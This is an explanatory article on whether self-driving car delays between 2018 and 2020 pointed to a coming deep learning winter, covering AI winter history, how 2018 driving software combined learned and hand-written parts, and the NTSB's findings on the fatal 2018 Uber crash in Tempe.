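# Self-driving car delays as evidence for a coming deep learning winter, 2018–2020

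## What an AI winter is, and what carmakers had promised by 2018

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. Between 2018 and 2020, a number of researchers, bloggers and journalists expected one soon, and much of their evidence came from self-driving cars. Companies had promised driverless taxis by dates between 2018 and 2021 that looked increasingly unlikely, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The cars relied partly on deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's advances in AI, so some observers took these problems as a sign that the technique was near its limits and that investors would soon leave. The cars did arrive late, but investors stayed, and in 2026 AI was in an investment boom.

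### The idea of an AI winter

The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the worry that the field had promised too much. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead, in which the Pentagon's big computing programme collapses "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". Japan abandons its own national project, the startups fail, large companies lose interest, and the backlash is so strong that nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott thought this unlikely, but said some people were already calling it the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

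Popular accounts often trace to this panel the idea of a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, ending serious research. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits that chain to the AI researcher Daniel Crevier. The panelists did not agree on this sequence. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press irrelevant and worried about big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups full of people with little training in the subject. Schank expected that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and research funding would suffer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed customers would give up on AI. He thought that someone who hoped for a marvel and got a merely useful program would end up better informed about AI, and would keep paying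 as long as a reasonable share of projects worked. Anyone who predicts a winter from a missed deadline has to accept Schank's view or find another reason why disappointment in one product would reduce funding for the rest.

Histories usually list two AI winters, but the first, in the 1970s, is disputed. In the conventional account, it began with the Lighthill report of 1973, a hostile review commissioned by the British research council, and a decision by the US Congress to limit the Pentagon's research agency to work of direct military use. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh concedes that a few elite laboratories may have suffered but finds no general decline. Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

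Nobody disputes that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. The computer maker DEC, for example, had 59 technical staff looking after its systems by 1989, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, though work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving research. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose during this winter.

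### Deep learning

The recovery of the 2010s came from a different technique, deep learning, a form of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights and passes the results to the next layer. To train the network, a program feeds it an example, such as a photograph, and compares its output with the correct answer. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the network can often label photographs that were not in its training data, without a programmer having written rules for what each object looks like.

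Researchers had the main parts of this method by 1986, but for a long time they lacked the data and computing power to use it well. That changed in 2012 at the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep network they had trained on graphics processors. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15% of the time, against about 26% for the best rival. An investment rush followed. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and many people outside the field took notice for the first time. Picking out pedestrians and cyclists in a self-driving car's camera images is much like the ImageNet task, so it was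 natural to expect progress on one to carry over to the other.

### The vocabulary of driverless cars

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time. A Level 4 car needs no human within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds and weather in which it is meant to work. A Level 5 car needs no human anywhere a person could drive. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, began running minivans near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in late 2017, but kept them inside a mapped boundary, or "geo-fence". The company planned to widen that boundary to take in about 600 square miles of the city, Fortune (2017) reported.

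A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver aboard. Companies first test with a safety driver, who must take over when the system fails. A disengagement occurs when the system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. California required companies testing there to report disengagements every year, which made them the most common public measure of progress. This measure is rough because a company can lower its count by choosing easier roads.

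Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, used a similar measure in 2018 to judge the industry's timetable. He estimated that interventions by safety drivers would have to fall by more than 60% every year for driverless cars to launch in the early 2020s, and progress was much slower than that. Eleanor Cummins, who quoted the estimate in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, put the real improvement at 20% in some years and in single digits in others. A fall of 60% a year cuts interventions about a hundredfold in five years, while a fall of 20% a year takes about 21 years to do the same.

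### What the companies had promised

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made the boldest and most frequent promises. In October 2015 he said that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years, and two months later he shortened that to two. In October 2016 he set a target of the end of 2017 for a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. Tesla did not make the trip by then. In February 2018 Musk told investors that the drive could happen in three to six months, and in March he said that self-driving would cover "all modes of driving" by the end of 2019. He usually didn't limit these promises to particular places or weather, so they were closer to Level 5 than anything the other large companies promised.

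On 16 August 2016, Ford announced a high-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021, in a press release reproduced by Electrek (2016). The vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals, and Ford said on its website that it would operate within geo-fenced areas. According to WardsAuto, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, told a Silicon Valley audience that the company would be mass-producing cars "with full autonomy in five years". A Level 4 taxi confined to a few well-mapped districts would have kept Ford's written promise, but a listener who had heard only Fields could fairly have expected much more. BMW had already named 2021 as well, as MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* pointed out.

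General Motors was more ambitious about timing. It had bought the startup Cruise in 2016 for more than $1 billion, and on 30 November 2017 it told investors that it would launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019. The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017) quoted the company's president, Dan Ammann, as saying that one such car could bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime. Ammann attached conditions. Fortune (2017) reported that safety would decide when the driver came out of the car, and The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quoted him as saying that the 2019 date held only "if we continue on our current rate of change". The date was therefore an extrapolation from current progress, and a slowdown in the technology would delay the launch.

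Through the first half of 2018, General Motors kept to its 2019 target. In January it asked the federal government for permission to deploy a Chevrolet Bolt with no steering wheel or pedals (Korosec, 2018, *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel*). On 31 May it announced that SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large technology investor, would put $2.25 billion into Cruise, at a valuation of $11.5 billion. The announcement, *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (General Motors, 2018), repeated the goal of "commercialization at scale beginning in 2019". SoftBank would pay $900 million at closing and the other $1.35 billion only once the cars were ready for commercial deployment.

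Waymo's promises were the most credible, because it alone had cars on public roads with no one in the front seat. In November 2017 it said it would invite members of the public to ride in them "over the next few months" (Waymo, 2017). On 27 March 2018, nine days after the Uber crash, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that Waymo's public service would open later that year. It also said it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, which could serve a million trips a day. In May Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, repeated the opening date at Google's developer conference. VentureBeat (2018) reported that anyone in Phoenix would be able to hail a car with an app, and that Waymo would not require a person in the driver's seat.

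### Three claims that often ran together

Within a few paragraphs, Cummins's article in Popular Science moves from the dates promised by Musk, General Motors and Ford to the death in Arizona, then to critics who thought deep learning had slowed, and from there to the chance of another AI winter. Many writers of the time reasoned the same way, combining three separate claims that each depend on different evidence.

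The delay claim, that driverless cars would arrive much later than companies had promised, is the easiest to check if arrival is strictly defined. The claim gains support if the promised year ends with no robotaxi service running at close to the promised scale. A service that keeps safety drivers in the cars does not count against it. For example, Waymo opened its Phoenix service in December 2018, but only to hundreds of people who were already test riders, and with trained drivers supervising, according to Phoenix New Times (2018). A small service with empty front seats would count partly against the claim, because it would show that the technology worked somewhere.

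The stall claim is that deep learning itself had stopped improving, or soon would. It would be supported if results in vision, language and games stayed flat for several years while researchers kept adding data and computing power. New systems of the same basic kind that do what earlier ones could not would count against it. Cummins mentions that a network trained on pictures of house cats cannot extrapolate to a lion. This was a real limitation in 2018, but it would be evidence of a stall only if it persisted. A late car is also weak evidence of a stall, because the delay may be due to expensive sensors, hesitant regulators, failings in the hand-written parts of the software, or the public's refusal to accept from a car the error rate it accepts from a photo app.

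The predicted winter was a collapse of investment and interest in AI as a whole. After 1986, money, jobs and conference attendance declined for years across most of the field, and a new winter would have to be roughly that severe. One bad year followed by a recovery would not qualify, and neither would a collapse in robotaxi funding if investors moved the money to other uses of AI.

An AI winter can begin while the technology is still improving. Investors can pull out because they paid too much for it, and research can advance after they leave. In 1996, at the low point of the last winter, NCR began selling bank machines that read handwritten cheques with a neural network from Bell Labs.

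## How much of a 2018 self-driving car was deep learning

Most self-driving cars of 2018 ran on a modular stack, with separate software for perception, prediction, planning and control. Each part passed on its results in a form that engineers could inspect, such as a box around a cyclist or a line showing the cyclist's probable path. Deep learning handled most object recognition and a growing share of movement prediction. Choosing a path and following it still depended mainly on older methods and hand-written rules, so a car could fail even when all its neural networks had worked correctly.

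The best public evidence comes from Waymo and Baidu. Waymo described its software in a safety report and several blog posts but kept the code private. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, published the code of its driving platform, Apollo, so outsiders could count the neural networks in it. Companies divided the work differently, and the table gives only the usual arrangement.

| Part | Task | Usual method around 2018 |
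|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Find the car's position on a detailed map | Classical robotics |
| Detection | Find and label vehicles, people and traffic lights | Trained networks, with hand-set thresholds |
| Tracking | Follow each object over time and estimate its speed | Mostly classical estimation |
| Prediction | Estimate where each object will go next | A mixture of trained networks and simpler rules |
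| Planning | Choose a path and a speed | Mostly optimisation and hand-written rules |
| Control | Turn the path into steering, throttle and braking | Classical control theory |

### From the sensors to a labelled cyclist

Suppose a cyclist sets off from the kerb some way ahead of the car and will soon have to steer around a parked trailer. Waymo (2019) published a video of a similar case in which its software predicted that a rider would leave the bike lane to pass a trailer.

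Several kinds of sensor detect the cyclist at once. Lidar measures the distance to each point on the rider and the bicycle by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar tracks speed and works in rain and fog, and cameras add colour. The cars in Waymo's (2017) safety report also carried a 3D map, which the company's mapping team had made by driving test vehicles through the area. The map already contained the shape of the road, the crosswalks and the traffic lights, so the software could focus on moving objects.

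To use the map, the car must find its position on it. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by about 10 metres, enough to place the car on the wrong side of the road. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes how Baidu's cars used classical robotics to reduce the error to between 5 and 10 centimetres. Their map is a grid in which each cell holds the height of the ground and how strongly it reflects laser light. The software shifts the latest lidar scan across the grid until the two match best. It then combines that position with satellite and motion-sensor readings in a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that gives more weight to the more certain measurements.

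Self-driving software used deep learning for perception, such as recognising a cyclist. Perception was the most mature area for the technique, according to Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018). When Waymo's engineers first applied deep networks to detecting pedestrians, with help from the Google Brain research team, they cut the error rate a hundredfold within months. Many of the networks performed a single narrow task. In its early days, Waymo used one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, a company executive recalled in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

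Hand-written code surrounded even these networks. Peng, Yang and colleagues examined Apollo 5.0, a 2019 version, in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (2020). One network finds traffic lights in the camera image, and others estimate the probability of each colour. If no colour scores above 0.5, ordinary code records the light as unknown. Other code can correct a reading by checking what colour the light was a second earlier. With lidar, the software groups points into possible obstacles and discards any group whose confidence score falls below a threshold in a settings file. If an engineer sets that threshold too high, the car can miss a cyclist whom the network had detected.

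Tracking software then matches the cyclist's box in one frame with the box in the next and works out speed and heading from the change. Engineers usually did this with classical estimation, often using the same kind of filter that locates the car.

### Predicting the cyclist's path

The car has to plan for where the cyclist will be in a few seconds. The simplest method extends the cyclist's current motion in a straight line, which here would end at the back of the trailer. A useful prediction has to account for the trailer and for how cyclists usually behave. Waymo said that its models drew on millions of miles of driving and treated cyclists and pedestrians differently, because pedestrians move more slowly but can change direction more suddenly. Uber also used trained models for prediction (Uber, 2020). Peng and colleagues list trained models in Apollo 5.0 for the paths of vehicles and pedestrians,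 but none specifically for bicycles.

In *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, an IEEE Spectrum interview from about 2020, Ross asked two Toyota researchers how AI handled the different parts of driving. Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, said that prediction was "by far" the most problematic, ahead of perception and planning. He said that the problem would be much simpler if every car were automated, but that people are hard to predict.

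Pratt gave the example of a mother holding a child's hand at a red light and two teenagers with skateboards at the same corner. A human driver can guess that the teenagers are more likely to jaywalk without having watched 100,000 of them. Pratt called deep learning "high-performance pattern matching" and said a network could learn this pattern, but only if engineers knew in advance to train it on such cases. Wolfram Burgard, Toyota's head of automated driving technology, said people had also tried writing rules for such cases, but the rules were extremely hard to adjust and sometimes contradicted each other. He said carmakers partly made up for weak prediction with better sensing, by combining cameras, lidar and radar.

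In 2018, self-driving cars already used deep learning for prediction, although it was weak at the task. The hand-written alternative also had serious problems, and Pratt did not know of a third method that would do better.

### Planning and control

Once the software has a predicted path for the cyclist, it has to choose one for the car. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, explained how Baidu's cars did this. The planner places rows of points on the road ahead, covering at least eight seconds or 200 metres of driving, and joins them into many candidate paths. It then gives every path a cost:

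total cost = cost of abrupt steering + cost of passing close to obstacles + cost of straying from the lane's centre line

The obstacle term is zero for a path that stays well clear of the cyclist. It rises as the gap narrows and becomes very large inside a safety buffer. A search method called dynamic programming finds the path with the lowest total, which also determines the side on which the car will pass. A further calculation smooths the path. The planner then chooses a speed in much the same way.

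Path and speed affect each other, so the planner adjusts them in turn. In one example, the car and an oncoming obstacle approach each other at 10 metres per second and would meet 40 metres ahead. The planner first shifts the path sideways at that point, then slows the car to 5 metres per second for the pass. At the lower speed they would meet after 30 metres, so the planner moves the sideways shift there and lets the car speed up after the pass. The whole calculation takes less than a tenth of a second.

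This procedure uses no neural network. Engineers chose the terms and their weights, and no path may break traffic rules. By 16 May 2018, Baidu's cars had driven about 68,000 kilometres with the system.

Fan and colleagues designed this planner to replace one that relied more on rules. The older kind decides in advance how to treat each obstacle, such as whether to yield to it or overtake it. With several obstacles, there is often no path that fits all of those decisions, and planning fails. Baidu had seen this happen in its daily tests. The 2023 review *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* found that elaborate rules were still the most common approach to planning in modular systems, and that they often failed to cover the many situations that arise on the road. A car that froze behind the trailer could therefore have the same weakness as the rule-based expert systems of the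 1980s.

The last step is control, which turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. One common controller corrects the steering according to how far the car is from its path, how long the error has lasted and how quickly it is changing. Traditional controllers like this one were still the most widely used in 2020, according to *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving* (2020).

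Engineers also added safety systems that could overrule the rest of the software. In Apollo 3.0, the 2018 version, a module called Guardian stops the car if another module crashes. According to Apollo's documentation, the car comes to a slow stop if its ultrasonic sensors are working and detect no obstacle, and brakes hard if the sensors do not respond.

### Counting the learned parts

Peng and colleagues found 28 trained models and about 621,000 lines of code in Apollo 5.0. The models all dealt with traffic lights, lanes, obstacles or predicted paths, and none did the planning or control. The number of lines does not measure how much the code contributed, because a network stores what it has learned in its weights and needs little code to run. But where the models were used shows that people had written the part of Apollo that chose what to do.

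Waymo described a larger role for learning. Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019) quotes the company's technology chief, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying there was "hardly any part of our system where we don't use deep learning". Three months earlier, though, Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) had described the planner in its cars as a combination of machine learning and "explicit reasoning". These statements are compatible, since a network can help with a task without making the final choice. Clearly not all of Waymo's planning was learned, but outsiders could not tell how much was.

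### ChauffeurNet and Software 2.0

Waymo tested whether a network could take over the planning by copying human drivers. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes the experiment. Krizhevsky had co-created AlexNet.

ChauffeurNet worked from the output of Waymo's existing perception software rather than raw sensor data. The software produced a bird's-eye picture of the surroundings, 80 metres on each side, with the lanes, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The network then produced ten points, a fifth of a second apart, for the car to pass through, and a conventional controller steered the car. The researchers trained the network on about 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous human driving.

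Trained by imitation alone, the network handled stop signs and simple lane following, but it would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it. One reason is that small errors build up. If the car drifts half a metre off course, it is in a position good human drivers rarely get into, so the training data has few examples of how to recover, and the next error is likely to be larger. Another reason is that the network can learn to rely on the wrong cues. Human drivers are already slowing down as they approach a stop sign, so a network that receives the car's recent motion may learn to brake only when the car is already braking, and never start braking on its own.

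Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the examples to prevent this. They also created artificial examples in which the car had strayed and had to return to its path, and penalized collisions and leaving the road. In simulation, they ran 20 variations of each difficult situation. The network trained only to imitate never recovered from being pushed off course, while the final version always did. With the parked car, the final version collided in 10% of runs, against about half for the others. Some of those runs began at speeds that left too little time to steer around the parked car.

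The researchers compared each network's planned path with what human drivers had done in recorded data. The network trained purely by imitation made smaller errors than the final version, even though the final version drove far better. A network's score on recorded examples, the usual measure of progress in image recognition, could therefore be a poor guide to how well it would drive.

The final version drove a minivan on Waymo's private test track, but Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet fully competitive" with conventional planning. Waymo added that rare situations with little training data remained an open problem for deep learning. This is good evidence that deep learning could not yet do the whole job in 2018, although the researchers had fixed several of the failures by training the same kind of network better.

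Tesla was more committed to replacing hand-written code. Its director of AI, Andrej Karpathy, explained the approach in a 2018 talk, "Building the Software 2.0 Stack" (reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot (Video)*, 2018). Software 1.0 is code that people write, and Software 2.0 is a network that learns its behaviour from training examples. Karpathy wanted networks to take over more of the driving software. To improve how the car handled yellow lights, an engineer would then collect more pictures of yellow lights, which are much rarer than red or green ones, instead of writing a new rule. One group at Tesla built the network, and another chose and labelled the images. The talk was mainly about computer vision, where networks had already replaced most of the older methods, while Software 2.0 was still only planned for the rest of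 the car.

### Nvidia's single network

The most radical alternative to the modular stack is end-to-end driving, in which one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor data into driving actions or a planned path. The chipmaker Nvidia tried a simple version in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), training a network to steer from a single front camera's images. The researchers wanted to avoid both hand-picked features, such as lane markings, and the long lists of "if, then, else" rules that engineers build on them.

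The network was small, with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. It learned to reproduce a human driver's steering. By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving in different kinds of weather and light. The team also added shifted and rotated images, paired with steering that would bring the car back to its lane. Waymo later added artificial errors for much the same reason. The network's early layers learned to respond to the edges of the road, although the team had not trained it to detect roads.

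To test the network in simulation, the team counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. They assumed that a human would need six seconds to correct each one:

autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions ÷ seconds driven) × 100

The simulation counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in ten minutes would give a score of 90%. On real roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered 10 miles of a divided highway without any intervention. If each takeover on the 98% drive also lasted six seconds, a driver would still have had to step in about every five minutes. Because the network only steered, it could not have slowed down for the cyclist.

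There was a good argument for going further in this direction. In a modular stack, each part passes on only what its designers thought important. For example, a bounding box records a cyclist's position but not the glance over the shoulder that would warn a human driver. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this loss of information as a weakness of modular systems, along with errors that grow as they pass from part to part. Bojarski and colleagues expected a network trained as a whole to perform better eventually, because training would improve the driving itself rather than an intermediate goal such as finding lane markings.

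Most companies nevertheless kept the modular stack. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, they could test its parts separately and replace one without rebuilding the others. After a mistake, engineers could check whether the car had, for example, failed to detect a cyclist or had detected the cyclist and planned badly. With a single network, they had no separate record of what the car had detected. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that they still needed ways to verify that their network was robust. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) found that how well an imitating network coped with new conditions varied considerably between training runs, depending on its random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

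Learning from raw sensor data also takes more examples. Bansal and colleagues gave this as their reason for feeding ChauffeurNet a simplified picture. The simplified picture also made it easy to simulate dangerous situations. Pratt told Ross that companies including Nvidia had tried the end-to-end approach, but that it had generally not worked very well.

### What a failed car could show about deep learning

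A missed launch date doesn't show which part of the car failed, so it can't by itself be counted against deep learning. If the detection network mistakes a cyclist for a bush, deep learning has failed at the task it was best at. But if a threshold removes a correct detection, or the planner finds no path that satisfies all its rules, the fault is in choices that engineers made by hand.

Companies relied on hand-written planners partly because learned planners were worse, and networks could not yet predict what people would do as well as an ordinary driver could. The delays were therefore still fair evidence that deep learning could not handle driving by itself in 2018, and that adding it to older methods had not produced a car that was ready on time.

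The delays were much weaker evidence that deep learning had stopped improving. Nvidia's project had grown out of a small radio-controlled car from about 2004 that steered with a neural network and crashed on average every 20 metres. In 2016, Nvidia's car drove 10 miles without an intervention. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the small car drove through a cluttered alley, which is harder than the highway the later car drove on, but the improvement was still large. Burgard, at Toyota, thought existing techniques were still making progress, though more slowly than a few years earlier.

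## The Uber crash of March 2018 and what investigators found

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is one of the few failures of the period that outsiders can trace through each part of the driving software. Uber gave the car's logs to the independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the last seconds. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for a gentle stop. The software then kept reclassifying her, and its rules discarded the record of her movement and delayed braking. The safety driver was looking down to where her phone was streaming a television show.

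The board published a four-page *Preliminary Report* in May 2018 and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. Bloggers who cited the crash in mid-2018 as a sign of a coming AI winter could have read only the preliminary report. It stated that the system first detected Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact, and that Uber did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving. The final report corrected the timing and described a more complicated braking rule. It also explained, as the preliminary report had not, how the software lost track of Herzberg's movement.

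### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been in autonomous mode for 19 minutes, with one safety driver at the wheel. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, where the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing from the car's left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The road was dry and had street lighting.

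The table follows the log in the final report. "Unknown" stands for the software's category "other".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
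| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

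The car was about 350 feet from the pedestrian when it first detected her. Stopping in that distance from 44 mph requires a steady deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the maximum Uber allowed its software.

### The unstable labels

The NTSB did not specify which parts of Uber's software were neural networks. The best guide is *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a talk by Uber engineer Matt Ranney published in June 2018, which described the system in general and not the crash. Ranney said perception was "mostly learned models", while prediction combined learned models with hand-coded algorithms. The planning software enforced traffic laws and speed limits. By that description, the changing labels were mainly a failure of learned perception.

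The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever labelling her a pedestrian. The final report gives two accounts of why. One passage attributes the wrong labels to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which would mean that a design choice affected even the labelling. Elsewhere, the NTSB says the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there. The second account fits better with the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which explains how the software predicted paths for pedestrians outside crosswalks. If the second account is right, the wrong labels came from perception, and the missing crosswalk affected only the next stage, path prediction.

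### The rules for prediction and braking

Uber's software assigned a goal to most labelled objects. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

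Whenever an object's label changed, the software also ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path, so Herzberg's predicted path kept resetting to stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record a short history of her positions, it combined that history with the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A straight line through her earlier positions would probably have shown that she was walking into the car's path.

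Uber had good reason to prepare for people crossing outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, safety drivers said they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them to handle this. In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, Brad Templeton, who blogs about self-driving cars, wrote that a pedestrian walking a bicycle is "not an obscure thing" and that Uber should have encountered it often in testing.

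The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a rule that Uber called "action suppression" then delayed its response. The rule applied when avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of change in deceleration above 5 metres per second cubed. The software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over first. It did not warn the driver when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

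Even without the pause, the car could not have reached the maximum braking Uber allowed before the impact. Uber's limits let deceleration increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left.

In May 2018, Meyer relayed a report that Uber blamed the crash on the software that decides whether the car should avoid an object (*Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*).

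### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled these systems whenever its own software was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another when they conflicted.

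Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate how well the system would have performed. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

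With the factory system off, Uber relied on the safety driver. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been checking the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's records showed no interaction, and streaming records showed a programme playing throughout the trip.

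The car's dashboard video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds before impact, but it makes the road look darker than it was. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer in the car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

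The board also blamed Uber for making such inattention likely. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried a second employee to record problems. Uber then had one person both monitor the car and record problems, which let it run more cars. General Motors' Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

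Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety department or formal safety plan. It did have a technical team for system safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

In its final report, the NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, correctly objected that this list left out the driving system, though the board's findings did cover the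 software's inability to classify Herzberg or predict her path. The board expected an experimental system to fail and held Uber responsible for failing to protect people when it did, so its conclusion about the cause doesn't establish how good the technology was.

### Whether the crash exposed a limit of deep learning

The changing labels are the best evidence that it did. Deep learning suited labelling objects better than any other driving task, and this object was a person with a bicycle, on a dry, lit road that Uber's cars had driven thousands of times. If a system could fail there, it was reasonable to doubt that it would soon handle the much stranger situations a car eventually meets.

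Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second braking pause because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. A hand-written rule was therefore making up for unreliable hazard detection. Templeton noted in *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* that Uber's safety report of November 2018 also listed delays in its perception system among the flaws the company wanted to fix.

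But the sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and a car can avoid an object without identifying it. The software could have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian, and probably also if it had mislabeled her but kept a continuous record of her positions. Better perception, or better rules for using the data it had already produced, might have saved her.

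Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020), which discussed legal responsibility, similarly argued that in this crash the NTSB had found easily understood programming decisions by ordinary people. Some lawyers had expected that nobody would be able to trace a self-driving car's mistake to human fault, because its algorithms learn behaviour that their programmers did not specify. The article's argument is true of the prediction and braking rules, but the NTSB did not explain why the software assigned the wrong labels.

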